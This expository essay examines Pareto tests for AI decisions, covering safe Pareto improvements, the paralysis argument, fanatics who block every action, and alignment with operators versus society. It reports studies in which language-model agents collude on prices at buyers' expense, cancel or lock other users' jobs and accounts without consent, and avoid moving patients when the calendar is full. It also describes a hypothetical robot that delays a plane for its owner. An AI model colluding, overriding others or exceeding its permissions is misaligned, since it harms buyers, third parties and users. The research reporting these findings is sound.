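Sometimes people agree on which baseline to use but disagree about what would happen under it. Suppose the factory and the villagers are about to go to court over the river, at a cost of 3 each. The factory is sure it will win, so it expects to end up with 10 − 3 = 7 and won't stop dumping for less. The villagers are just as sure they will win, so they expect to end up with −3 and won't pay more than 3. No payment looks like an improvement to both sides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that the parties may also hide their real expectations, since a side that claims to be sure of winning can hold out for better terms.

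But both sides could agree to use a free arbitrator who they know would rule exactly as the court would. Each side saves 3 whoever wins, so they don't need to agree on who would have won. A deal like this, which leaves every party at least as well off however things would otherwise have gone, is called a safe Pareto improvement.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each leaves its decision to a commission of experts, who can send the army to demand the desert or use the army only for defence. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war. The two governments agree to give their commissions new instructions. Each commission must now choose between sending an unarmed leader to demand the desert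 and making no demand, and must treat a clash of leaders as though it were as bad as a war. The commissions face the same strategic problem as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make the same choices, but if both demand the desert, the countries now avoid a war.

| Who demands the desert | Original payoffs (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
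| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In every row, each country does at least as well as before. Formally, the modified game *G′* is a safe Pareto improvement on the original game *G* if *u*ᵢ(Π(*G′*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) with certainty for every player *i*, where Π(*G*) and Π(*G′*) are the outcomes when the commissions play each game. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the matching one, because otherwise a country that sent an unarmed leader could face an army.

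The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, has a research agenda on such agreements between AIs. For instance, two AIs might commit to bargain as they would have anyway and to accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. The agenda also describes "surrogate goals", where an agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then target the new goal, so carrying out the threat won't harm the agent's original goal.

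The method removes the need to agree on how the original game would have gone, but it rules out some changes that would make both players better off in expectation. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the default might give one player 4 and the other 0, with even odds on who gets the 4, so each expects 2. An alternative gives both of them 3 for certain, but it isn't *safe*, because whoever would have got 4 loses 1.

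There may also be several safe improvements to choose from. Suppose Aliceland proposes a version of the agreement under which it peacefully annexes the desert if both leaders demand it. Both countries prefer either version to the original game, but Aliceland prefers the new one and Bobbesia the old one, so they have something else to bargain over. Macé and colleagues show in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that players who can read each other's strategies can still avoid the worst outcomes without settling such disputes. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, each player has a reason to adopt a certain kind of strategy, and if they all do, nobody ends up worse off than under their least preferred efficient deal. For two countries dividing a territory, this means each does at least as well as if it had handed over the whole territory.

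If an agreement ensures that a failed negotiation no longer leads to war, each side may demand more than it would have before. Even if the agreement improves on every outcome of the original game, it could then leave someone worse off than if nobody had proposed it. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers requiring each side to make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. Each side must then be able to verify what the other would have done in that case.

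A safe Pareto improvement doesn't correct an unfair starting point either. The arbitrator applies the same law as the court, so if the law wrongly favours the factory, the villagers still lose the river. The agenda lists it as an advantage that its main examples preserve each side's bargaining power, because higher demands could make conflict more likely and lower ones could make a party easier to exploit. But a slaveowner's bargaining power would be preserved too, and a safe improvement could spare both slaveowner and slave the costs of a fight while leaving the slavery in place. The guarantee also covers only the players. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the desert as sparsely populated, but the people who live there have no commission to represent them, and the table doesn't include their payoffs.

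## Is there any action that leaves nobody worse off?

If a Pareto test counts everyone an action might affect, including the people who live in the desert, it is hard to find any action that passes.

### Many people, each with a small chance of harm

Suppose an action gives each person an independent 99% chance of escaping harm. With *n* people, the probability that everyone escapes harm is 0.99ⁿ.

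| People affected | Probability that everyone escapes harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

To have a 50% chance of harming nobody among a million people, an AI would have to keep each person's risk of harm to about one in 1.4 million.

These figures assume that the risks are independent. If a single fault would harm either everyone or no one, the chance that everyone escapes harm stays at 99% however many people there are. But if an AI has to choose one of 100 households to go without power during a shortage, each household has a 99% chance of keeping its power, while the chance that they all keep it is zero. When people compete for jobs, flats or customers, one person's success often means another's failure, so the chance that nobody is harmed can be lower than the table shows.

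Calabresi's 1991 law journal article *The Pointlessness of Pareto* reaches a similar conclusion without using probabilities. He argues that if a change would help somebody and hurt nobody, someone would already have made it. Anyone who objects to a change must believe, rightly or wrongly, that they will lose something by it. He concludes that at any given moment, no Pareto improvements remain to be made. In his view, this holds even when bargaining costs are high, because they limit what people can achieve today just as friction limits an engine, and reducing them is an innovation like any other.

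Calabresi counts losses broadly. In his view, people lose if they envy the winners, think the winners don't deserve their gains, or give up a bargaining chip by failing to object. He grants that if only money counted, somebody could still block a change that left nobody worse off.

He also grants that a discovery can make everyone better off, and expects people to adopt it as soon as they know about it and can do so without hurting anyone. His argument therefore allows for continual Pareto improvements, which could include an AI inventing a cheap vaccine or correcting a typo when Ana asks. The argument is more of a problem for an AI that searches existing laws and institutions for reforms that hurt nobody, because if nobody has made a well-known reform after many years, somebody probably expects to lose from it.

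### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Even correcting a typo may eventually harm someone. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) starts with a drive to the supermarket. The driver slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can determine which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so the drive may bring a person into existence who would otherwise never have lived. That person will delay other people in turn, so the effects spread.

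The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand are fatal, so roughly one in a hundred of the extra drivers will be in a fatal crash. But the trip to the supermarket also prevents other drivers from existing, some of whom would have caused crashes. As far as anyone can tell in advance, the trip is as likely to prevent deaths as to cause them. An AI that keeps Ana at her desk for an extra minute changes the timing of other people's days in the same way.

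MacAskill and Mogensen argue that these effects do not cancel out for people who hold two common moral beliefs: that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons for giving someone else an equally large benefit. They imagine a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns the roller $1 but will also either kill a person or save one. People who hold these beliefs should refuse to roll, and going to the supermarket is a similar gamble with many more lives at stake.

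Suppose a death you cause counts twice as much as a death you allow, while saving a life counts the same whether you do it or let it happen. You expect 1,000 early deaths and 1,000 lives saved whether you drive to buy groceries or stay at home. Staying at home, which only allows the deaths, scores −1,000 + 1,000 = 0. Driving, which causes them, scores −2,000 + 1,000 = −1,000, plus the value of the groceries. On these assumptions, you should stay at home unless the groceries are worth 1,000 lives, and the same reasoning rules out nearly everything else you might do. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it to question the beliefs that lead to it.

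An AI that follows a Pareto-only definition accepts a more extreme version of the second belief. A single death makes an action fail the test, whether the action saves a thousand people or a million. The definition doesn't explicitly distinguish doing harm from allowing it, but using a baseline in which the AI does nothing has much the same effect, because only harms that follow from the AI's actions count against it. If the baseline is the present state instead, even doing nothing fails, because some people will be worse off tomorrow than they are today.

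A Pareto test could leave out people who exist only because of the action, since they have no welfare in the baseline to compare with, but those people will harm others who would have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an action owes their existence to it.

D'Alessandro (2025), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, applies the argument to AI. An AI forbidden to do anything with a nonzero chance of causing serious harm could do almost nothing. But an AI with a less absolute aversion to causing harm might try to restrict what humans do, because nobody could cause harm if nobody existed. A strict Pareto prohibition would at least rule that out, since the people the AI restricted would be worse off.

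Some people answer the paralysis argument by saying that you don't do harm if another person's free choice comes between your action and the result. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it would still be wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if he could buy them elsewhere. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a different view of causation. If you cut off a bank robber in traffic, he robs the bank a few minutes later than he would have, and in one sense you caused the robbery that took place, but few people would blame you. This doesn't help a Pareto-only AI, because if the delay means that a customer walks in during the robbery and gets shot, that customer is worse off whoever is to blame.

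MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, where the possible benefits are large enough to compete with the unforeseen harms. The forum post objects that a longer human future also contains more harms, so by their reasoning it would be wrong to make such a future more likely. Even if this objection fails, a Pareto-only AI can't use the solution, because no benefit to future generations would make up for one person's loss.

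### People who count other people's gains as losses

Thomas Cederborg's objection to Dalrymple's proposal would apply even if an AI could foresee everything. Suppose that welfare means satisfied preferences and that the AI counts everybody. Gregg and Jeff each object to any improvement in a heretic's life, but their religions disagree about who the heretics are. Everyone is a heretic according to at least one of the two religions, so improving anyone's life would leave Gregg or Jeff worse off.

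Suppose the AI cures Cleo of an illness. If Gregg regards her as a heretic, the cure makes him worse off. If he doesn't, then Jeff does, and the cure makes Jeff worse off. The same is true of any benefit to anyone, so no action that helps someone can pass the test. The AI can't pay Gregg to accept the cure either, because Jeff regards Gregg as a heretic and would object to the payment.

Whether such an action exists depends on how hostile Gregg and Jeff are to each other. Suppose Gregg receives *x* extra cakes and Jeff receives *y*. Gregg's welfare changes by *x* − *ay* and Jeff's by *y* − *bx*, where *a* and *b* measure how much each man minds the other's cakes.

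- If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, giving each man one cake makes both of them better off by 0.5.
- If both are 1, no number of cakes can help one man without hurting the other.
- If both are 2, *destroying* one cake belonging to each man makes both better off by 1, because each loses a cake but enjoys the other's loss twice as much.

In general, extra cakes can produce a Pareto improvement only if *ab* is less than 1. People who dislike each other still trade, so most real hostility is probably below that level. Cederborg's argument holds only if some people's hostility outweighs anything the AI could offer them, but very few such people are enough. If one person in a hundred million were like this, there would be about 80 in the world.

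A later version of Cederborg's argument needs only one fanatic and one target. The fanatic believes that a powerful AI would have a duty to punish the target, and would rather have no superintelligence than let an AI that neglects this duty determine the fate of the world. If the AI punishes the target, the target, who doesn't want to be punished, is worse off than in a world without superintelligence. If it doesn't, the fanatic is worse off. So creating a powerful AI is never a Pareto improvement on a world without one. Cederborg thinks the fanatic's position is built from ordinary moral attitudes. Many people would think badly of a witness who could safely report a serious crime and didn't, and many care who holds power as well as what they do with it.

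The argument can work without hostility. In another of Cederborg's examples, Intef and Ahmose both want an AI to restore an ancient Egyptian temple. Builders had reused the stones of an older temple in a newer one, which was later destroyed. Intef wants the older temple back and Ahmose wants the newer one, but there are only enough stones for one of them. If each would rather have no superintelligence than one that makes the wrong choice, every option leaves somebody worse off.

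Leaving people out of the test can let some actions pass, but those actions may be terrible. Suppose the AI counts only Bob, who considers half of all people heretics and wants them to suffer, and Dave, an altruist who wants people's lives to go as well as possible on average. Both would prefer the plan in the table to a world without superintelligence.

| | Welfare of non-heretics | Welfare of heretics | Average |
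|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan | 20 | −10 | 5 |

In Cederborg's example, every plan that both Bob and Dave accept harms the heretics, because Bob won't agree to anything else. Bob gets the suffering he wants, and Dave gets a higher average. A worse baseline makes the outcome worse for the heretics. If everyone would be at −5 without superintelligence, Dave would accept a plan that left the heretics at −25 and everyone else at 20, because it would raise the average to −2.5.

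People like Bob also gain bargaining power if a lottery decides what happens when negotiations fail. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg criticises a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which every human has a delegate who negotiates over what a powerful AI should do. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle any vote, so even a tiny group might get everything it wants.

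Yudkowsky has accepted the criticism, and he gives an example in which people can demand more if they want to do more harm. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth 1 to everybody, while 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone but themselves. If a randomly chosen person decides, each member of the majority can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would be better off accepting a deal worth 0, so the minority can demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. If the hell were worth only −10, the majority could expect 0.89 from the random choice and would have little reason to give much away.

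Dalrymple's rule would prevent this by allowing the lottery winner to pick only Pareto improvements. But if Gregg and Jeff are among the people who count, there are no Pareto improvements.

### Making the test easier to pass

A designer could have the AI ignore very small losses, but these can add up. If the AI ignores losses below 0.01 points, it can make 1,000 decisions that each reduce Ben's score by 0.009, for a total loss of nine points, without ever failing the test. The cutoff also has to mean the same thing for everyone, which requires an interpersonal comparison, because rescaling Ana's numbers by 100 turns a loss of 0.005 into a loss of 0.5.

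Ignoring small *probabilities* of harm raises a similar problem. The philosopher James Lenman argues that people should ordinarily disregard consequences that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply by imagining a button that gives you a modest benefit but might kill someone, with a probability just low enough to ignore. If you then learn that the button might kill a million people, with the same probability, surely you should reconsider. The cutoff therefore has to depend on how bad the harm would be, and someone has to decide how much risk of each harm is acceptable. D'Alessandro adds that a cutoff alone doesn't help an AI choose between two forbidden options, even if one would cause a thousand deaths and the other human extinction.

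Judging an action by its expected effect on each person seems more promising. The remote effects of a trip to the supermarket are as likely to help any particular person as to harm them, so they leave nobody worse off in expectation. D'Alessandro endorses a reply of this kind by the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who argues that if an action doesn't increase anyone's risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

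MacAskill and Mogensen reject this solution because of a case they take from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town is considering buying an ambulance with an on-board AI that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents, and the ambulance would kill one pedestrian and save five patients each year. If every resident has the same chance of being the pedestrian killed, and the same chance of being one of the patients saved, buying the ambulance lowers each resident's annual risk of death by 4 in 10,000. Everyone gains in expectation, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use the ambulance.

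Some readers will disagree about the ambulance, but a designer who approves of it is making a moral judgment that a fair chance of being saved makes up for being killed. The designer also has to decide when to apply the test. Buying the ambulance passes, but running over a particular pedestrian who is standing in the road fails. If people disagree about the odds, someone must also choose whose expectations to use. Many losses, such as a company losing a contract to a rival, are easy to predict, so judging by expectations doesn't remove them.

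The usual solution for Gregg and Jeff is to ignore hostile preferences, which involve wanting another person to fare badly as an end in itself. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice because he thought utilitarianism rested on goodwill towards others. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any preferences about what other people should get, even generous ones, because this lets some people's interests count more than once. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended "laundering" preferences before using them to make collective decisions.

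Ignoring Gregg's hatred is reasonable, but it isn't neutral. As Calabresi puts it, once we dismiss a loss as unworthy, "we have introduced a nonunanimously held value into the scheme." Gregg, for one, doesn't hold that value. Other cases are less clear, such as a victim's wish to see an attacker punished, or an egalitarian's objection to the rich getting richer while the poor stay where they are. Harsanyi could make these judgments openly because his theory already compared people's welfare. Such judgments are more awkward for a designer who chose the Pareto test to avoid imposing contested values.

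The designer could instead define welfare as happiness or objective goods, so that Gregg's disapproval matters only if it makes his own life go worse. This moves the moral judgment into the definition of welfare. And if Cleo's cure made Gregg miserable, he would still block it.

Gregg, Jeff and many other fanatics might change their minds if they knew more and thought about it for longer, but a single holdout can be enough to block every action. If there are 80 fanatics and each independently has a 90% chance of relenting, the probability that they all do is about 0.02%. Designers could keep adjusting the process of reflection until everyone relents, but they would then be deciding what Gregg ought to value. Cederborg thinks this would be a mistake.

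Cederborg proposes a safeguard that gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences about that person an AI adopts. Gregg could keep his hatred of heretics, but the AI would have to give Cleo a say before adopting his preference that she suffer. In one of Cederborg's examples, a man likes to crack his knuckles and everyone else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. An AI that does what the group wants would change him, but one with the safeguard would leave him alone. Cederborg considers the safeguard necessary for any AI that takes its goals from billions of people, but far from sufficient to make it safe.

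The safeguard would protect Cleo from Gregg, but it assumes the moral judgment that people should have special authority over their own lives. Sen proved that even a very limited guarantee of such authority can conflict with the Pareto principle. The safeguard also requires a way of deciding whom a preference is about. The villagers' preference that the factory stop dumping waste concerns the factory's owner as well as their own water. If the owner has a say over whether the AI adopts that preference, he can use it to keep polluting, but excluding him means someone has already decided that the river is the villagers' business and not his.

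## What should an AI do when its user gains and a stranger loses?

Ana and Ben are the only applicants for a job, and each has a 50% chance of getting it. If an AI assistant helps Ana with her application, her chance rises to 60% and Ben's falls to 40%. The help fails a Pareto test that counts both applicants, because it leaves Ben worse off. If the test counts only the assistant's user, the help passes, however much the job matters to Ben.

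Ben can get an assistant too. Suppose the job is worth 100 points to either of them, and working on an application with an assistant takes up an evening worth 4 points. The table shows how many points each can expect.

| Who uses an assistant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Ana only | 56 | 40 |
| Ben only | 40 | 56 |
| Both | 46 | 46 |

Ana does better with an assistant whether or not Ben uses one. She gets 56 instead of 50 if he doesn't, and 46 instead of 40 if he does. The same is true of Ben. If each assistant considers only its own user, both applicants get help, their chances return to 50%, and each has lost an evening.

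Counting both applicants strangely lets Ana keep her advantage because she asked first. After she gets help, Ana is at 56 and Ben is at 40. Helping Ben catch up would take 10 points from Ana, so his assistant has to refuse.

The total doesn't favour helping either, since it falls from 100 to 96 and then to 92. The best reason to help is that it can benefit people the table leaves out, such as the employer. Reminding Ana to mention relevant experience makes the employer more likely to pick the better candidate, which could easily be worth more than an evening, whereas inventing experience for her makes the employer more likely to pick the wrong one.

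An assistant that weighed everyone's interests case by case might also let its user down. If Ben has been out of work for a year, the job might be worth 200 points to him. Help that shifted a tenth of the chances from him to Ana would then lose him 20 points and gain her 10, so the assistant would have a reason to do a poor job on Ana's application. Few people would rely on an assistant that might do this. Societies mostly handle the problem by regulating how people compete. Ana may present herself as well as she honestly can, but she may not lie or sabotage Ben's application. Such rules can do more good than case-by-case weighing, even though somebody loses whenever an employer makes a choice.

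### When the stranger is in danger

Ignoring the stranger is harder to defend in other cases. Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to have her flat fumigated this afternoon. The agent notices that the gas could seep into the flat upstairs, where Cleo, who works nights, sleeps during the day. The agent could message Cleo, who would then have to spend the afternoon somewhere else.

If the test counts only Ana, the agent has no reason to send the warning, which would take her a minute and perhaps lead to an awkward conversation. If it also counts Cleo, the fumigation fails the test either way, because Cleo loses her afternoon if she is warned and might die if she isn't. The test also can't rank the two versions of the plan, since Ana is slightly better off without the warning and Cleo is far better off with it.

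Anyone willing to compare a minute of Ana's time with Cleo's life can see that the warning is better, even without a precise scale of welfare. An agent that declines to make the comparison and carries out the request as given leaves Cleo asleep in a flat that may fill with gas.

### Serving the operator or serving everyone

Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. An AI system is *directly* aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates and controls it. It is *socially* aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and whom the beneficiary doesn't compensate.

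In an example from Korinek and Balwit, Mark builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed. Better engineering might solve the first problem, but the second needs someone other than Mark to intervene, which is why they regard social alignment as a problem of governance.

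They accept some externalities. They write that an AI system that creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs "may well be worth implementing" if society would choose that balance of good and bad effects. They discuss two ways of finding the balance, adding up everyone's utility or looking first at the worst-off person, and either can approve a change that makes some people worse off.

Both methods assume that society can rank all the options. Korinek and Balwit accept that it usually can't, so they settle for a partial ordering made up of the comparisons on which people generally agree. This resembles the Pareto criterion, but it only requires people to agree that an option is better for society, which they can do even when it leaves some of them worse off. Nearly everyone would agree that Ana should warn Cleo, probably including most people who have had to make such a call themselves.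 Korinek and Balwit also require only near-universal agreement, so one fanatic can't block everything.

The partial ordering doesn't rank the options in contested cases. Sometimes people agree that operators should be free to decide for themselves, for instance about how to compete in a market, and this would cover Ana's application. Otherwise, whatever the AI does will be contentious. Korinek and Balwit also warn against relying on an operator who wants to benefit everyone, because a supposed altruist becomes a dictator if they are wrong about what society prefers or if society changes its mind.

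In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a household robot loyal only to its owner, Harriet. When she realizes that she has promised to attend both her anniversary dinner and a meeting with the UN secretary-general on the same evening, the robot arranges to delay the secretary-general's plane. Russell doubts that laws would be enough to restrain such a machine, because it would look for loopholes.

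The other version gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Harriet comes home tired and hungry, and the robot tells her to make her own dinner because it is leaving to help people in another country who need it more urgently. Russell points out that nobody would buy this robot, so nobody would build it and the needy strangers would get nothing. He suggests that a robot should have some extra loyalty to its owner, and that a society might have to compensate the owner if it wants the robot to help others. Compensation would make up for the owner's lost services, but the taxpayers who fund it may be worse off.

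### Good for everyone at the table

A deal can benefit everyone involved because it harms someone outside it. *GTAlign* trains a model to maximise "social welfare", defined as √(*UL*), where *U* is the user's welfare and *L* is the language model's. The formula leaves out everyone else, so the training method could fail to account for such harm.

Half of the user's welfare, *U*, is the quality of the answer, and the rest rewards brevity and speed. The model's "welfare", *L*, combines answer quality, brevity and how well the model reasons about the conversation as a game. The overall score is the square root of *U* times *L*, which falls to zero if either side gets nothing. This is meant to stop the training from neglecting one side, but it isn't a Pareto test even for the two of them. If *U* rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while *L* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

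The method raised this score by 7.2% on the kinds of task used in training and by 10.5% on others, and users' satisfaction rose by 11.3%. These results cover the users and the model, but the formula has no term for Ben's chances of getting the job. Third parties count only indirectly, through a set of harmful requests on which an answer scores well for quality if the model detects the bad intent and steers the conversation somewhere safer.

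Price fixing is a clearer case of a win-win deal at outsiders' expense. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market with four sellers. At the competitive price of 1.33, no seller can gain in a single round by changing its own price. At the monopoly price of 2.05, the sellers' joint profit is highest. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the sellers' combined profit from 0.33 to 0.80 per round and lowers the buyers' surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, from 1.02 to 0.36. All four sellers gain, but the buyers lose more than the sellers gain.

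Counting the buyers doesn't fix the problem. If one seller cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others keep theirs, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's profit falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Under a test that counts everyone, price rises fail because buyers lose, and price cuts fail because rivals lose. The test therefore protects whatever price the market already has, even if a cartel set it.

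### Do AI sellers collude?

Researchers have been testing whether language models running rival businesses will keep prices high. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that most of the evidence comes from simulated markets.

In *A Push Down the Mountain*, a work in progress, Margolin (2026) put a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, in the position of a bank accused of rigging the price of silver. Across 260 simulations, another trader asked it to collude. The model colluded 5% of the time when the request was neutral, 25% when the trader stressed possible losses, and 33% when the trader used blame. Pressure from the model's own managers made it trade 10 to 19 times as much but not collude more. The survey describes an earlier experiment in which pressure from an authority figure did increase collusion among sellers.

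An AI can also benefit its user at strangers' expense without being asked to. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets where sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest one gets all the customers. Ordinary pricing algorithms usually end up charging close to cost in such markets. They compared two ways of using language models. In the first, the model saw the full history of its rival's prices and named one price each round. In the second, it saw a summary of its own results and every 25 or 50 rounds chose a range of prices, with a probability for each. Consumers kept 15% of the surplus when both sellers used the first set-up and 95% when both used the second.

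In their written plans, models in the first set-up often mentioned avoiding price wars, and sometimes they rejected a profitable price cut because the rival might respond by cutting its own price. These plans may not reveal the models' real reasons, but changing what the models saw did change the prices. In a related market with slightly different products, hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. Each variation had only five runs, with widely varying results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

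In the market for identical goods, total surplus stays the same whatever the price, so every pound the sellers gain is a pound the buyers lose. Adding up the pounds gives no reason to prefer the outcome where consumers keep 95% to the one where they keep 15%. Anyone who objects to the high prices has to argue about who should get the money, for instance that buyers should because they are poorer than the firms' owners. In the market with different products, high prices also drive customers away, and the first set-up destroyed 12.9% of the welfare available under competition.

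Lee tested the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each company's settings allowed. Lee told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination, and the models couldn't communicate. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. In the table, a seller index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. A buyer index of 0 means buyers do as badly as under a monopoly, and 1 means they do as well as under competition.

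| Models running the four firms | Average price | Seller index | Buyer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The GPT firms earned less than they would have under competition, and their customers did worse than under a monopoly, because prices had risen so high that many buyers left. Four of the 20 Gemini markets got stuck at a price of 3.00, where each firm earned less than half its competitive profit. The models produced text describing this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. An AI that pursues its own side's gain at other people's expense can therefore fail to achieve that gain.

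Mixing models from different companies did not reliably protect buyers. Buyers did well when each firm used a different model, but sellers' profits were highest when Gemini was paired with Claude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that differences in patience should make collusion harder, because an impatient seller has more to gain from cutting its price now. Larger models may behave differently from the ones Lee tested. Lee also cites some evidence from real markets, though not with language models. In research on German petrol stations, margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

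Small changes in instructions can also affect the prices AI sellers charge. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, partly repeated an influential experiment by Fish and colleagues, using DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of GPT-4. Two sellers competed for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the models to maximise long-run profit. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs when the instructions stressed not undermining profitability, but in only 29% when they pointed out that a lower price can sell more.

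Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions reduced the overcharging but did not eliminate it. Charging each seller expected damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller lowered them even more. The damages worked by making the buyers' loss count in the seller's own results, which is what Korinek and Balwit mean by internalising an externality.

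Communication makes collusion easier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes games in which three to eight Claude agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Even without one, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

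### One loyal agent for each person

Giving the buyers agents of their own might seem to solve the problem, since everyone would then have someone on their side. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when each person has an agent and they all need the same limited resource. They compared this with a single agent acting for everyone, in four settings:

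- Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs, which was too small for all of them.
- Four programmers wanted their code tested and merged before a deadline, with only one or two machines to test it.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already fully booked.
- Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people arranged a shared meal or trip, and one of them had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

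The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings, where the separate agents could message each other. The research and programming figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the patient they displaced with no appointment at all.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per person | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per person |
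|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

For shared meals and trips, the single agent honoured the particular request about twice as often as the separate agents. When the separate agents working on the research budget couldn't message each other, they achieved only 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

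Excessive loyalty explains only part of this, because many agents did nothing. In the research setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the meal and trip setting, agents often placed the order before reading the message that contained the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 attempts, 73% succeeded if the agents had to read their messages first, compared with 46% if nothing was changed. These are coordination failures, and better procedures can fix many of them without making any agent less loyal to its user.

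In other failures, one user's agent did act against another user. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved *more* total value than runs of the same scenario without it. All of this interference would fail a Pareto test, though much of it would pass if only total value counted. A user whose job was cancelled has a reasonable complaint about judging by total value alone, even if someone else's job was more important.

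At the clinic, the calendar was full, so agents could get an urgent patient seen in time only by moving someone with a routine appointment. That person lost a convenient slot, so every successful booking failed the Pareto test. Opus 5's agents often avoided moving anyone. In more than half of the cases where an urgent patient missed the deadline, the agents had booked that patient for a later day. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, and both did better than the single agent.

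The single agent doesn't leave everyone better off either. In one research scenario, four people's jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), but the budget was 100 million. Any plan had to disappoint someone, and the best one started with the most important jobs.

Sometimes the users' goals can't be combined. Anthropic asked three Claude agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. With the newest model tested, Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had apologised, cleaned up and asked a human to step in. With two older models, the conflict was mostly settled by force or left unresolved. No language would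 have satisfied all three users, so asking them to resolve the conflict was better than fighting for one of them.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe how their models should treat people other than their users. Neither uses a no-losers test.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but doesn't violate the safety codes that protect others. When a request might harm someone, Claude is supposed to weigh the possible harm against the benefits. The considerations include how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they have consented to the risk, and how much difference Claude's help would make. Anthropic also counts an unhelpful answer as a drawback. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create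 mass-casualty weapons, apply regardless of the benefits.

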